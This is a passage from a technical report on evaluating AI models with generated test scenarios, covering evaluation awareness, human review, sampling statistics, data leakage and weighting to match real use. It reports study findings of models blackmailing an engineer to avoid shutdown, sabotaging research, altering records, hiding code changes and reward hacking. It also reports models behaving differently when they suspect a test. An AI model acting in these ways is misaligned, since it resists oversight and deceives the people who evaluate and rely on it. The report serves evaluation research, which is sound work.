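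If recognition made models behave better, more realistic tests should find more failures. The results so far don't show a consistent pattern.

Kissane and colleagues found no significant change in Sonnet 4.5's reward hacking when the win rate rose to 32.8%. Reward hacking rose slightly in the older Sonnet 3.7, but the uncertainty was large. Most models tested with Petri's second version also misbehaved about as often as before. The exception was the fall in drastic actions, which missed opportunities may explain.

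With critique refinement, scores for concerning behaviour rose for Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash but fell for GPT-5.5. The researchers traced much of this to changes in the audits. Standard Petri often gave GPT-5.5 evidence of wrongdoing, a blunt order to stand down and nobody to contact, and the model sometimes responded by emailing a regulator. The refined audits replaced that situation with subtler requests inside routine work. Sonnet 4.6 was more likely to go along with these, often after identifying the problem in its reasoning.

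Making a test more realistic can therefore change both the model's suspicion and the situation it faces, so a change in the failure rate doesn't show which was responsible. The same problem affects results from Gram, a similar tool for auditing Gemini agents. Measured sabotage fell to near zero after researchers made the environments more realistic and reduced the nudges to misbehave.

Other experiments try to change only the model's suspicion. One approach, called steering, strengthens or weakens particular patterns in a model's internal activity. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes how Anthropic used steering on Sonnet 4.5 to suppress patterns associated with fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned tests less and misbehaved more. This would be expected if recognising tests had been improving its behaviour, but suppressing those patterns could have had other effects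 too. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* reports that steering changed safety-related behaviour in other models by different amounts and in different directions.

Researchers can also edit the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reviews several such experiments and calls the evidence mixed. Schoen and colleagues found that models took fewer covert actions when they reasoned about being in a test. Aranguri and Bloom found that such reasoning increased refusals by Kimi K2.5 on FORTRESS, a safety benchmark. But Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff found only limited effects in open-weight models.

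This last experiment covered eight models and 2,000 questions about safety, alignment, moral dilemmas and politics. Inserting a sentence that identified the question as a test about a third of the way through a model's reasoning had almost no effect. Inserting it at the very start raised the share of noncommittal answers to political questions by 11.3 percentage points. The models may often settle on an answer early and mention the test only afterwards.

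Small average effects can also hide larger ones in individual models. GPT-OSS-120B's political answers moved 26.1 points towards the left-leaning option, while other models that changed became more noncommittal. The models rarely gave harmful answers on the safety and alignment questions, so recognizing a test could not improve their scores much. Removing a sentence about a test doesn't necessarily remove a model's suspicion that it is being tested, since the models often expressed it again when they continued.

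The kind of test a model suspects may also matter. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* reports that Qwen3-32B complied with FORTRESS requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it thought the user was testing its ability to follow instructions than when it thought the user was testing its limits. An overall rate of evaluation awareness combines these two cases, even though they are associated with opposite behaviour.

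Recognising a test clearly affects how some models behave in some tests, but the size and direction of the effect vary too much for a standard correction. An evaluator could estimate the effect for a particular model by running the same tasks in more and less realistic environments, while keeping the opportunity to misbehave equally noticeable. If the failure rate rises with realism, the rate originally measured was probably too low. An unchanged rate is some reassurance, but Kissane and colleagues warn that a model might change its behaviour only when it is almost certain that a situation is real. Current simulations may not be convincing enough to reveal this.

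## Human checks before variants are used to test or train a model

A realistic variant can still be faulty, for example because its expected answer is wrong. People can catch many of these faults by reading the variants before anyone runs them. But at two minutes each, one reviewer would need about 167 hours to read 5,000 variants, so evaluators often check only a sample. Even reading every variant doesn't reveal some properties of the set as a whole.

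### What a reviewer decides about each variant

A reviewer has four questions to answer about each variant. In the refund example, they might work like this:

- Does it test the intended behaviour? A customer who only asks how to clean the heater gives the assistant no chance to promise a refund wrongly.
- Is the expected answer right? If the plug has sparked, the assistant should grant the refund.
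- Could it happen? An order record that shows delivery before purchase could not.
- Does it repeat another case? Two students with different names and the same complaint are nearly one test.

A program can do some of the checking before people do. Hu, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipate and Learn*, built 200 scenarios that test whether an assistant can anticipate what a user will need next. Their program checks each scenario's structure, including whether every reference points to a fact that exists. People then read all 200 to judge whether the facts are consistent, the requests follow naturally and the later requests are predictable.

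Expected answers need particular attention. For *MindEdit-Bench* (2026), a test of spatial reasoning about photographs, annotators reviewed 1,172 candidate questions. Of the sound questions, only 75.6% had a correct model-written answer. The annotators kept the other sound questions and corrected their answers, and a different annotator then checked each decision. Spatial reasoning is hard for models, so the error rate may be lower in other subjects.

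Some faults are easiest to see when a reviewer reads related variants together. In *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026), each problem has a plain version and three versions with added context. A second annotator checks all four, and the problem goes into the benchmark only if every version passes. Among other things, the annotator checks whether supposedly irrelevant context helps to solve the problem. Other faults appear only when a reviewer considers the whole scenario. Reviewers for *SocialArena* (2026), which tests social intelligence, flag cases that satisfy each rule separately but are implausible overall.

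People often disagree about whether a scenario could happen. In *Generation and annotation of item usage scenarios in e-commerce*, Hagiri, Okamoto and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o-mini write 2,925 uses for household products, and three people judged each one. All three accepted 82.9% of the uses, and at least two rejected 3.0%. Requiring unanimous approval would therefore remove 499 uses, while a majority vote would remove 89. Individual raters rejected between 2.38% and 21.5% of the uses they read, though this may be partly because different groups judged different products.

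Hagiri and colleagues then sorted the 89 uses that a majority had rejected. Only eight described an improbable situation. Another 21 weren't uses of the product, such as taking a guinea pig to the vet as a use for pet food. Those 21 fail the question about intended behaviour, so an evaluator would learn what to fix from separate answers to the four questions, but not from a single verdict of "implausible".

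The faults were also unevenly spread. Seven of the 89 came from one product, a kitchen paper holder, because the model kept describing uses for the paper. An evaluator who finds one faulty variant should therefore check others from the same seed. Faults were more common late in each list. The first five uses for each product made up about half of the set but contained only 28 of the 89 faults.

### What a sample can rule out

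Suppose an evaluator draws 100 of 5,000 variants at random and finds no faults. If a share $p$ of the whole set is faulty, the chance of a clean sample of size $n$ is $(1-p)^n$. The largest $p$ that still leaves a 5% chance is

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

This approximation is called the rule of three. For a clean sample of 100, it gives about 3%, so as many as 150 of the 5,000 variants could still be faulty.

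Having 150 faulty variants in a set of 5,000 may be too many if the behaviour under test is rare. If the measured failure rate is 2%, there are 100 failures, and the faulty variants could account for all of them. To be confident that at most 0.2% of the set is faulty, a tenth of the measured rate, the evaluator would need to check a sample of about 1,500 variants and find no faults.

Running the variants first and then reading all 100 failures is more efficient, and it shows directly how many failures came from faulty cases. This misses variants that wrongly count as passes, so the evaluator should also read a random sample of the 4,900 passes. If a sample of 300 contained no faulty variants, the upper limit on faulty variants among all the passes would be about 1%, or 49.

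The estimate is also imprecise when a sample does contain faults. If 5 of 100 sampled variants are faulty, the 95% confidence interval for the fault rate in the whole set is about 1.6% to 11.3%, or 80 to 565 of the 5,000 variants.

These calculations require a random sample. In *ForesightSafety-SAGE*, Jia, Tong and colleagues (2026) had a model write 960 scenarios that test whether agents stay within their authority, covering 16 types of risk. Two people reviewed 160 of the scenarios, ten of each type, and 95.9% of their verdicts were passes. But the researchers took the first ten of each type in the order an automatic filter had left them. If the filter put better scenarios first, the rest of the set could be worse, and calculations based on the 160 would not reveal this.

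If all variants of a seed share its faults, checking ten variants from each of ten seeds amounts to checking only ten cases. Even if the check finds no faults, up to about 26% of the set could still be faulty. Drawing the 100 variants individually from the whole set avoids this problem.

The formula also assumes that the reviewer notices every fault, but the crowdworkers who spot-checked Perez and colleagues' model-written questions overlooked wrong answer keys and missing answer choices. If a reviewer notices only half the faults, a sample of 100 can appear clean even when about 6% of the variants are faulty.

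### Agreement between reviewers

Having two people review the same variants shows whether they apply the same standard, but the share of cases on which they agree can be misleading. If nearly all variants look fine, two reviewers will agree on most of them even if their rejections have nothing in common. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of cases on which the reviewers agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each reviewer accepts a case. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

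Suppose two reviewers each accept 90 of 100 variants and give the same verdict on 90. By chance, they would both accept 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% and both reject 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so the agreement expected by chance, $p_e$, is 0.82. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.44. It is this low because the reviewers agreed on only five of the 15 variants that at least one of them rejected. Each reviewer rejected another five that the other accepted.

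The review by Jia and colleagues is a more extreme case. Their two reviewers agreed on 147 of 160 scenarios, or 91.9%. They gave 13 failing verdicts between them and disagreed on 13 scenarios, so they never failed the same one. Kappa is therefore zero or slightly negative, though this estimate is rough because there were so few rejections. The 91.9% is no evidence that the reviewers shared an idea of what a faulty scenario looks like, but the low kappa doesn't mean that the scenarios were bad.

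An evaluator can estimate how often a reviewer catches faults by planting some faulty variants. If the reviewer catches 16 of 20, the catch rate is about 80%. If the reviewer then finds no faults in a random sample of 100, that would limit the faulty share to about 3.7%, instead of the 3% limit for a reviewer who catches every fault. Goldfarb and colleagues similarly include extra examples of rare categories when experts label AI responses about the news. They then measure agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance, and revise the instructions if it falls below 0.67. Alpha was 0.72 for whether a response was neutral and 0.65 for which way it leaned.

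These checks, like Gupta and colleagues' comparison of Bloom's judge with human scores, test whether responses are scored correctly. The scenarios can be faulty even when a judge scores every transcript correctly, so the evaluator needs to check both.

Assigning one reader to each case lets a team check a large set. For *You Really Didn't Get That?* (2026), a test about indirect and playful Chinese online comments, seven annotators divided 6,400 model-written questions among themselves. They accepted, revised or rejected each question after comparing it with a label that people had already given the comment. But without a second reader, nobody can measure how often annotators would disagree.

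### Scenarios refined until an agent fails

*Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) combines generation and review in one pipeline. Its scenarios test whether an agent meets requirements that the user would expect but doesn't state. In one scenario, the user asks the agent to connect a colleague's AirPods so that the two of them can listen to a podcast with one earbud each. To pass, the agent must also switch the phone to mono sound, centre the volume balance and make sure the podcast is still playing.

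A generating model writes a scenario from a persona and a category, such as accessibility or catastrophic risk, using actions available on an iPhone. An agent then attempts the scenario. If it succeeds, the generating model reads what the agent did and makes the scenario harder, for instance by adding a time limit or a step that has to come first. This repeats until an agent fails or the number of attempts reaches a limit.

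People then review the scenario in three stages. An author edits it. Two experts separately check that an agent could discover the hidden requirement, that users in general would share the expectation, and that each pass condition has a clear yes-or-no answer. The scenario goes forward only if the reviewers are unanimous. The last stage also tests difficulty. At least one leading model must score 70% or less on the scenario, and at least one must score 100%. Finally, Sirdeshmukh and Wetter remove near-duplicates, which leaves 205 scenarios.

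Human checks matter more than usual because the loop rewards anything that makes an agent fail, including an unfair requirement. In the AirPods scenario, for example, switching to mono pauses the podcast. If real phones don't do that, an agent could fail by doing what would work on a real phone. Requiring at least one model to score 100% also helps, because it shows that the scenario is solvable. But it removes any scenario that every model fails, and failures common to all current models may be the most important to find.

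The best of the 16 models passed 48.3% of the scenarios. This figure is useful for comparing models, but it doesn't measure how often an agent overlooks what its users expect. For example, if all the models pass 940 of 1,000 ordinary requests, all fail 10, and they split on the other 50, the gate keeps only those 50. An agent that fails 25 of them has a measured failure rate of 50%. On the original 1,000 requests, it fails those 25 plus the 10 that every model fails, a rate of 3.5%.

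The measured rate could also stay high as models improve. If the next generation splits on only five requests in 1,000, the evaluator can generate 10,000, keep another 50 and measure about 50% again. Reweighting also can't undo the loop's rewriting, which makes the requests harder before the gate selects any.

Sirdeshmukh and Wetter also acknowledge that the scenarios reflect their own view of what users expect. Reviewers may all agree only because they have similar backgrounds.

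### Real, expert-written and generated prompts in one set

Goldfarb and colleagues also want to test for known weaknesses, but they don't rely on generated prompts alone. Their prompts about politics and the news come from three sources:

- Real prompts come from forums and social media, with very little editing, so they keep the messy phrasing and unclear purpose of what people write.
- Experts write prompts for situations that rarely come up naturally, such as a question built to draw out a particular bias.
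- A language model writes prompts to fill the remaining gaps, and companion prompts for controlled comparisons.

Writing the companion prompts is a particularly good use of generation. If someone on a forum asks for the best arguments for stricter gun laws, a model can write the same request for looser ones. A difference between the answers then can't come from the wording. Real conversations would rarely contain such a close match.

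Goldfarb and colleagues aim to keep 65% of the prompts the same from round to round so that they can compare results over time, and they update the rest as the news changes. They fix this core before each round and don't change it based on how the models perform, which avoids the bias of a difficulty gate.

Even with real prompts included, the overall score doesn't estimate prevalence, because the set deliberately contains enough high-risk prompts for reliable results and its average depends on how many prompts come from each source. An evaluator with a mix like this should at least report results on the real prompts separately. Even the real prompts may differ from what people ask an AI system, since many forum posts are addressed to other people.

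### Why a set of good cases can be unrepresentative

Reviewers could approve all 120 variants in the grid of refund requests without noticing that it has too many parents of newborns and no lost receipts. Each parent is believable individually, and reviewers see only the cases that were generated.

Representativeness is a property of the whole set, so checking it requires comparing the set with real use. Reading the prompts more carefully doesn't help much, since people in Chalkidis's experiment picked generated prompts as the most real almost as often as genuine ones.

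Strict review can make a set of variants less representative. Real users send confused, incomplete and odd requests, and a reviewer who looks for plausible, well-formed cases may reject the variants most like these requests. If any one of three reviewers can reject a case, the strictest has the most influence. An evaluator could test for this by mixing real requests in with the variants. If reviewers reject 15% of the real requests, their standard for what could happen is too narrow.

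### Faults and leakage in training

Faults in variants are harder to correct after training than after testing. An evaluator who finds a wrong answer key can remove the case and recalculate the score. But if a model was trained on that case, it may have learned the wrong behaviour, and the developer may have to retrain it.

Test scores also become unreliable if the training and test variants come from the same seeds. Suppose a developer makes five variants of each seed and holds back a random fifth of all the variants for testing. The chance that a test variant has none of its four siblings in the training set is $0.2^4$, or 0.16%. Nearly every test case therefore shares a seed with a training case, so a high score may only reflect memorization of the seeds.

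This kind of leakage is easy to overlook. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) uses a small pilot to predict how precise a larger evaluation will be. One of its datasets is GSM-Symbolic, a maths benchmark with templates at three levels of difficulty, all based on the same 100 questions. The researchers first separated the pilot and held-out templates within each level. Most of the pilot's questions still appeared in the held-out set at another level, and one of the corrections they were testing looked better than it should have. They then split the data by original question, which they recommend for any benchmark made by varying seeds. They add that leakage may not explain the whole change in the correction's results.

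Splitting by seed may not be enough if all the cases come from one source. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) tests classifiers that detect malicious prompts. On new prompts from the datasets it had trained on, one classifier rated a random malicious prompt as more suspicious than a random harmless one 99.7% of the time (an AUC of 0.997). This fell to 91.2% when the researchers kept the whole test dataset out of training. Cases from one generating model share patterns, so a developer should also test on cases from a different generating model, and on kinds of scenario absent from the training set.

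*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) generated training documents from one group of test scenarios but not from another. If a model improves only on the first group, it has probably learned those scenarios and little else.

### Anthropic's results on scenarios unlike the training data

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic dealt with a failure it had found in generated tests, fictional scenarios in which Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers had Claude generate tens of thousands of similar scenarios, called honeypots because each offers a tempting chance to misbehave, and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on responses in which the model turned it down.

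They also tried a very different dataset, in which a user facing an ethical dilemma asks Claude for advice. The table shows how often, on average, the trained models misbehaved in three honeypot tests about blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

| Training data | Size (tokens) | Misbehaviour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None of these | – | 22% |
| Honeypots, ordinary good responses | 30 million | 15% |
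| Honeypots, responses that reason about ethics | 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice on dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |
| Advice on dilemmas, without the final rewrite | – | 19% |

Every response in the first honeypot dataset avoided the bad action, yet the training had little effect. Responses that also explained why the action was wrong worked much better. For the advice dataset, Claude rewrote each response in a last step to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document about how Claude should behave. Skipping that step removed most of the benefit, whereas skipping an earlier rewrite of the users' prompts made no clear difference. So when scenarios are used for training, someone has to judge the quality of the responses too. An automatic judge can be a poor choice for this. When Kutasov and colleagues selected responses with the preference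 model that Anthropic used in training, the results were worse, and they think that model was a bad judge of such situations.

Training on scenarios similar to the honeypot tests did not reduce misbehaviour on separate automated audits, although the problem looked solved from the honeypot results alone. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without making it much rarer in general. The model trained on advice did better on a broader assessment, although its training data looked nothing like the honeypots and was far smaller than either honeypot dataset.

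Anthropic's released models show a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 trained on generated honeypots and almost never resorted to blackmail in the tests. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which did not train on those honeypots. The two models differ in many other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments.

Other work by Anthropic also found that training can carry over to unfamiliar scenarios. A model first went through an extra stage of training based on its specification. Training it on simple one-message conversations then improved its behaviour in a test where it acts as an email agent and discovers it may be replaced. The test involves tools and long documents, which the conversations did not.

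These results show improvement from one set of artificial scenarios to another. Kutasov and colleagues say they can't rule out harmful behaviour in situations that their tests don't cover. When Anthropic later tested agents in new simulated workplaces, it found them altering records, hiding a code change and mislabelling a transcript. The original blackmail tests could not have revealed these behaviours.

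## Weighting generated cases to match real use

Even if every variant is sound, the overall failure rate depends on how many variants of each kind the set contains. This is why Anthropic cautions against taking Petri's absolute scores at face value. Suppose 18 of the 181 seeds give a model a chance to lie to the user, and it lies in half of the transcripts from those seeds, or 5% of all transcripts. If the researchers add another 18 such seeds, the figure rises to 9%, although the model hasn't changed. Neither percentage is an estimate of how often the model lies in real use until someone weights the seeds to match that use.

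### Post-stratification

Post-stratification is the standard way survey researchers correct a sample with the wrong mix. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) uses it to estimate how much of the web is machine-written, weighting the rate within each group of pages by that group's share of all the pages. An evaluator can do the same with generated cases by sorting them into kinds, measuring the failure rate of each kind, and weighting that rate by the kind's share of a real-use sample. The result is the prevalence sum from the start of the report, where $w_k$ is the share of kind $k$ in the real-use sample and $f_k$ is its failure rate on generated cases.

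In this hypothetical example, an evaluator has generated 1,000 requests of each of three kinds:

| Kind of request | Share of real use | Failures in 1,000 cases | Failure rate | Share × rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Routine | 90% | 1 | 0.1% | 0.09% |
| Ambiguous | 9% | 20 | 2% | 0.18% |
| Dangerous | 1% | 300 | 30% | 0.30% |

The raw failure rate is 321 out of 3,000, or 10.7%. The weighted rate is 0.57%, about a nineteenth of that. A million requests would produce 107,000 failures at the raw rate and 5,700 at the weighted rate.

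*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) makes this kind of projection without weighting the prompts. It multiplies a model's average failure rate over 90 prompts by the expected number of queries. This predicts failures in deployment only if the 90 prompts are as hard, on average, as what users send.

An equal split can also make a model look too good. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes an idealised AI system that is reliable near tasks it has mastered and less reliable in the gaps between them. A benchmark that tests each gap once gives too little weight to wide gaps, where more of the users' tasks fall. In the baseline case, the average error is twice as high for users as on the benchmark. For evaluators who have no usage data, the paper suggests reporting how much error rates vary between domains. In the example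 above, they range from 0.1% to 30%, and an evaluator who doesn't know each domain's share of use can't tell where in that range the true rate falls.

Truong and colleagues applied post-stratification to prompts that a model had rewritten for different personas. Their checks removed different questions for each persona, which could have left some personas with an easier test. So they sorted the original questions into ten groups by difficulty and weighted the remaining rewrites to restore the original mix of difficulty. This weighting makes the personas comparable, but it matches the benchmark's mix, which may be very different from the mix in real use.

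### How much depends on the rarest share

If dangerous requests make up 2% of real use and routine ones 89%, the weighted rate rises from 0.57% to 0.87%. A change of one percentage point in the share of dangerous requests raises the weighted rate by about half, and shares this small are hard to measure. If an evaluator reads 500 real conversations and finds five dangerous ones, the 95% interval for the share is about 0.3% to 2.3%. The weighted rate could then be from about 0.4% to 1.0%, even if the failure rates are exactly right. With 100 dangerous conversations in a sample of 10,000, the range for the weighted rate narrows to about 0.5% to 0.6%.

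Few people would read 10,000 conversations, so a classifier usually has to sort them. If it wrongly labels 1% of the routine requests as dangerous, the dangerous share appears to be 1.9% instead of 1%. A person should therefore check the requests that the classifier assigns to the rarest categories.

Real use also changes over time. Williams and colleagues found that ChatGPT's misbehaviour rates often varied more during one model's deployment than between that model and the next, though changes to the system prompt may partly explain this. They suggest using the most recent traffic, and their forecasts were more accurate with ChatGPT conversations than with WildChat's older ones.

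### Importance weighting

Post-stratification gives every case of the same kind the same weight. Importance weighting gives each case a weight of its own, equal to its probability in real use divided by its probability in the generated set. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) calls this the density ratio. If $p(x)$ is the probability of request $x$ in real use, $g(x)$ its probability in the generated set, and $y_i$ is 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass, then

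$$\text{weighted rate} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{p(x_i)}{g(x_i)}\, y_i$$

In the example, each routine case has a weight of 0.9 ÷ ⅓, or 2.7, each ambiguous case 0.27, and each dangerous case 0.03. The 321 failures therefore have a total weight of 2.7 + 5.4 + 9, or 17.1, and 17.1 ÷ 3,000 is again 0.57%.

Nobody knows the probability that a user will type a particular message, so an evaluator has to estimate the ratio. One way is to train a classifier to tell real requests from generated ones and convert its scores into weights. This works badly if the two are easy to tell apart, because the few generated requests that look real get very large weights and largely determine the result. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) describes a compromise that raises each ratio to a power. Smaller powers bring the weights closer together, which makes the estimate more stable but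 corrects less of the mismatch. Taking the square root of each weight in the example gives a rate of 2.7%, still nearly five times too high.

*Importance Sampling is All You Need* (2025) uses such weights to predict a model's score on new coding prompts from its results on existing ones. An evaluator could use the same method to predict a model's score on real requests, but only if the existing prompts include similar ones.

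### Requests missing from the generated set

Both weighting methods assume that the generated set contains every kind of real request, and that generated and real requests of the same kind fail at the same rate.

If the generated set lacks a kind of case, there is no failure rate for that kind to weight. For example, weighting the generated questions in Kucia and Gawlik's chatbot study by topic would still leave out the many student questions that no single page answered. Kucia and Gawlik point out that such gaps are visible before deployment and recommend treating the mismatch as a sign of risk.

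The size of the gap also limits what the weighted rate can show. If a share $u$ of real requests fits none of the generated kinds, and the weighted rate for the others is $r$, then

$$(1-u)\,r \;\le\; \text{true rate} \;\le\; (1-u)\,r + u$$

If $r$ is 0.57% and 1% of requests are missing, the true rate is between 0.56% and 1.56%. If 49% are missing, it is between 0.3% and 49%.

### Generated requests that are easier or harder than real ones

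The assumption that generated and real requests of the same kind fail at the same rate is harder to check, because it can't be tested by measuring how common each kind is in real use. If real dangerous requests fail 60% of the time instead of 30%, the true overall failure rate in the example is 0.87%, the same as if their share had doubled.

Zerhoudi, Mitrovic and Granitzer (2026), in *AutoSim*, found a difference of this kind in conversational search. On turns where real users found no relevant passage, a prompted simulator found one 57% of the time. Where real users retrieved little, the simulator overestimated the quality of the results by 0.136 on a scale from 0 to 1. An evaluator who weighted difficult turns to match their share of real use would therefore still get a score that is too high. Training the simulator on real users' behaviour made the estimates more accurate.

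Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) report in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that even rewording a query without trying to trick the model can change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. Two requests that any reader would group together may therefore have very different failure rates.

Steering simulated users towards rare conversations can also bias them. *Controllable User Simulation* (Tennenholtz, Meshi and colleagues, 2026) shows that this happens when a simulator's training labels describe how whole conversations turned out. For example, a developer might train a simulator on support chats labelled "customer becomes angry". Some of those customers became angry because the old assistant handled them badly, but the simulator would learn to produce angry customers even when a new assistant handles them well. It is safer to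 steer by facts settled before the assistant replies, such as what the customer bought.

Dividing requests into narrower kinds makes it more plausible that generated and real requests of the same kind fail at equal rates, because the requests within each kind are more alike. But it also leaves more kinds with no generated cases and makes each kind's share of real requests harder to measure.

### Oversampling dangerous situations

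Despite these problems, testing dangerous situations more often than they occur is an efficient way to study rare failures. If the 3,000 cases in the example matched the proportions in real use, only 30 would be dangerous and about nine of those would fail. The margin of error on the 30% failure rate would be about 16 points. With 1,000 dangerous cases, the margin is about 3 points, and the evaluator has 300 failures to read.

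The equal split also makes the weighted rate more precise, with a margin of 0.19 points compared with 0.27 for the real shares. The margin is smallest, at 0.16 points, when 62% of the cases are routine, 28% are ambiguous and 10% are dangerous. That 10% is still ten times the real share of dangerous requests.

The advantage grows as the situation becomes rarer. If it arises once in 100,000 conversations and the model fails in 30% of those cases, a random sample would contain about one such failure per 333,000 conversations. With 1,000 generated cases, an evaluator can estimate the failure rate to within about 3 points, and can use existing logs to estimate how common the situation is without running the new model on them. Williams and colleagues propose a similar approach, in which developers skew a sample of real conversations towards failures and then correct for the bias. They add that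 this wouldn't help if a new model's abilities create situations that the old conversations don't contain.

Weighting can correct a skewed sample only if the evaluator knows how far it was skewed. An evaluator who generates a fixed number of cases of each kind, and keeps the passes as well as the failures, knows this. But if an auditor rewinds and retries until the target misbehaves, nobody knows how likely the resulting conversation was, so weighting can't undo the selection.

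Angell and colleagues avoid this problem by skewing the model's answers instead of the requests. They steer a copy of the target model towards harmful answers, sample from the copy, and weight each harmful answer by

$$\frac{\text{probability that the target gives this answer}}{\text{probability that the steered copy gives it}}$$

An evaluator can calculate the probability of each answer under both the steered copy and the target model. If the steered copy gives a failing answer 10% of the time and the target gives it 0.01% of the time, each occurrence counts as 0.001 of a failure. The steered copy must be able to produce every answer that the target could give, or the estimate will miss some failures. In tests, the method matched estimates from ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The method measures how often a model fails on a given request, so an evaluator still needs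 to know how often users send similar requests.

A targeted test can also provide strong evidence without estimating how often harm occurs. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, considers a benchmark meant to show whether a model's harm rate is 0.1% or 0.05%. If none of 520 prompts produces harm, the odds of the higher rate fall only to 0.77 of their previous value. But if a targeted attack succeeds 90% of the time against an unsafe model and 10% of the time against a safe one, a single failed attack cuts the odds that the model is unsafe to a ninth of their previous value. These success rates are illustrative, and an attack that works equally well on safe and unsafe models would provide no evidence.

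### Prediction-powered inference

Weighting corrects the mix of requests but not errors in scoring. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced a method for scoring errors, called prediction-powered inference, in 2023. It combines many machine-made labels with a few human ones. Let $\hat{y}$ be the judge model's label and $y$ the human's, with 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass. If the judge labels $N$ responses and people also label a random $n$ of them, the estimate is

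$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \hat{y}_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (y_i - \hat{y}_i)$$

The first average is the judge's failure rate, and the second corrects it for the judge's typical error.

Suppose a judge reads 100,000 responses to real requests and marks 12% as failures. People check 1,000 of them and find that the judge wrongly marked 25 as failures and missed five. The 12% is therefore 2 percentage points too high, so the corrected estimate is 10%, with a margin of error of about 1.1 points. The 1,000 human labels alone would give a margin of about 1.9 points, and it would take roughly 2,900 human labels to match the smaller margin. The gain depends on how often the judge agrees with people.

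If the 100,000 requests had come from a generating model, the same calculation would give an accurate failure rate for generated requests. The human labels would correct the judge's mistakes, but the formula doesn't compare the generated requests with real ones. In the three-kind example, even perfect labels would still give the raw rate of 10.7%.

### Corrections for invented inputs

Byun, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Valid Inference with Imperfect Synthetic Data*, note that earlier work on prediction-powered inference doesn't cover samples in which a model wrote both the text and the labels. They generate each synthetic text from one real text. If results on the synthetic texts help predict human labels on the real ones, the synthetic data makes the estimate more precise. If not, it makes no difference in large samples. The method always needs real texts with human labels, so generated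 data can supplement a small real sample but can't replace it. They tested the method on social science tasks rather than on failure rates of AI systems.

*Multi-Source Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) uses importance weighting to make machine-labelled data from another source resemble the target population, then corrects the labels using human-labelled data from that population. An evaluator could use generated cases as the other source. But the human labels correct only the judge's labelling errors, so if the weights are wrong, the estimate will be too.

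*Valid Inference with Synthetic Data via Task Exchangeability* (Tan and Zrnic, 2026) describes a method for when real data exist for similar past questions but not for the current one. The method measures how far synthetic results were from real ones on the past questions, then adjusts the new confidence interval to allow for a gap of that size. In one test, a GPT model imitated survey respondents rating political and social groups from 0 to 100. Intervals that treated its answers as real were too narrow and missed the true averages. Intervals based on 33 earlier comparisons were wider and contained the true averages about as often as intended.

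An evaluator could estimate how large the gap between the generated rate and the rate in deployment might be by using past tests for which both are known. If the new test could just as well have been one of the past ones, and ignoring sampling error, there is a 95% chance that its gap will be no larger than the largest of 19 past gaps. With only four past tests, the chance is 80%. The assumption that the new test is like the past ones is doubtful if the new model has abilities that its predecessors lacked.

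## Whether results on generated cases predict behaviour in deployment

Weighting can estimate how often a model will fail in real use, but only a comparison with real use can show whether the estimate is right. An evaluator needs a forecast from before release and a measurement taken the same way afterwards. Outsiders can rarely make this comparison because they can't see users' conversations. OpenAI has done it for several of its own models, though it started from real conversations rather than generated ones.

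### How deployment simulation works

Williams and colleagues call their method deployment simulation. It has five steps:

1. Draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next response.
3. Search the new responses automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking, and add any to the list.
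4. Have a judge model label each response for every kind on the list. The share of responses with each label is the forecast.
5. After release, run the same judge with the same instructions on real conversations with the new model, and compare.

If a customer sent the shop's assistant four messages about a heater, the simulation might keep the conversation through the third message and have the new assistant reply to it. The sample needs no weighting, because messages drawn at random already occur in the same proportions as in recent use.

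The researchers tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven involve content that OpenAI doesn't allow, such as hate speech or help with self-harm. Most of the others are forms of dishonesty, such as inventing the result of a search. GPT-5 Thinking was the judge and labelled only the final response.

The data came from about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 between August 2025 and March 2026. Williams and colleagues used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They left out business accounts, the coding agent Codex, and any conversation with an attached file, so the results cover only part of OpenAI's traffic.

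The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before its release. They then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the real rates.

### Forecast and actual rates

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) compares forecast and actual rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour for each of three releases. Across these 60 forecasts, the correlation between forecast and actual rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. On this scale, forecasting 10 when the true rate is 20 is as wrong as forecasting 100 when it is 200. The median error was a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a true rate of 10 would be about 15 or 6.7.

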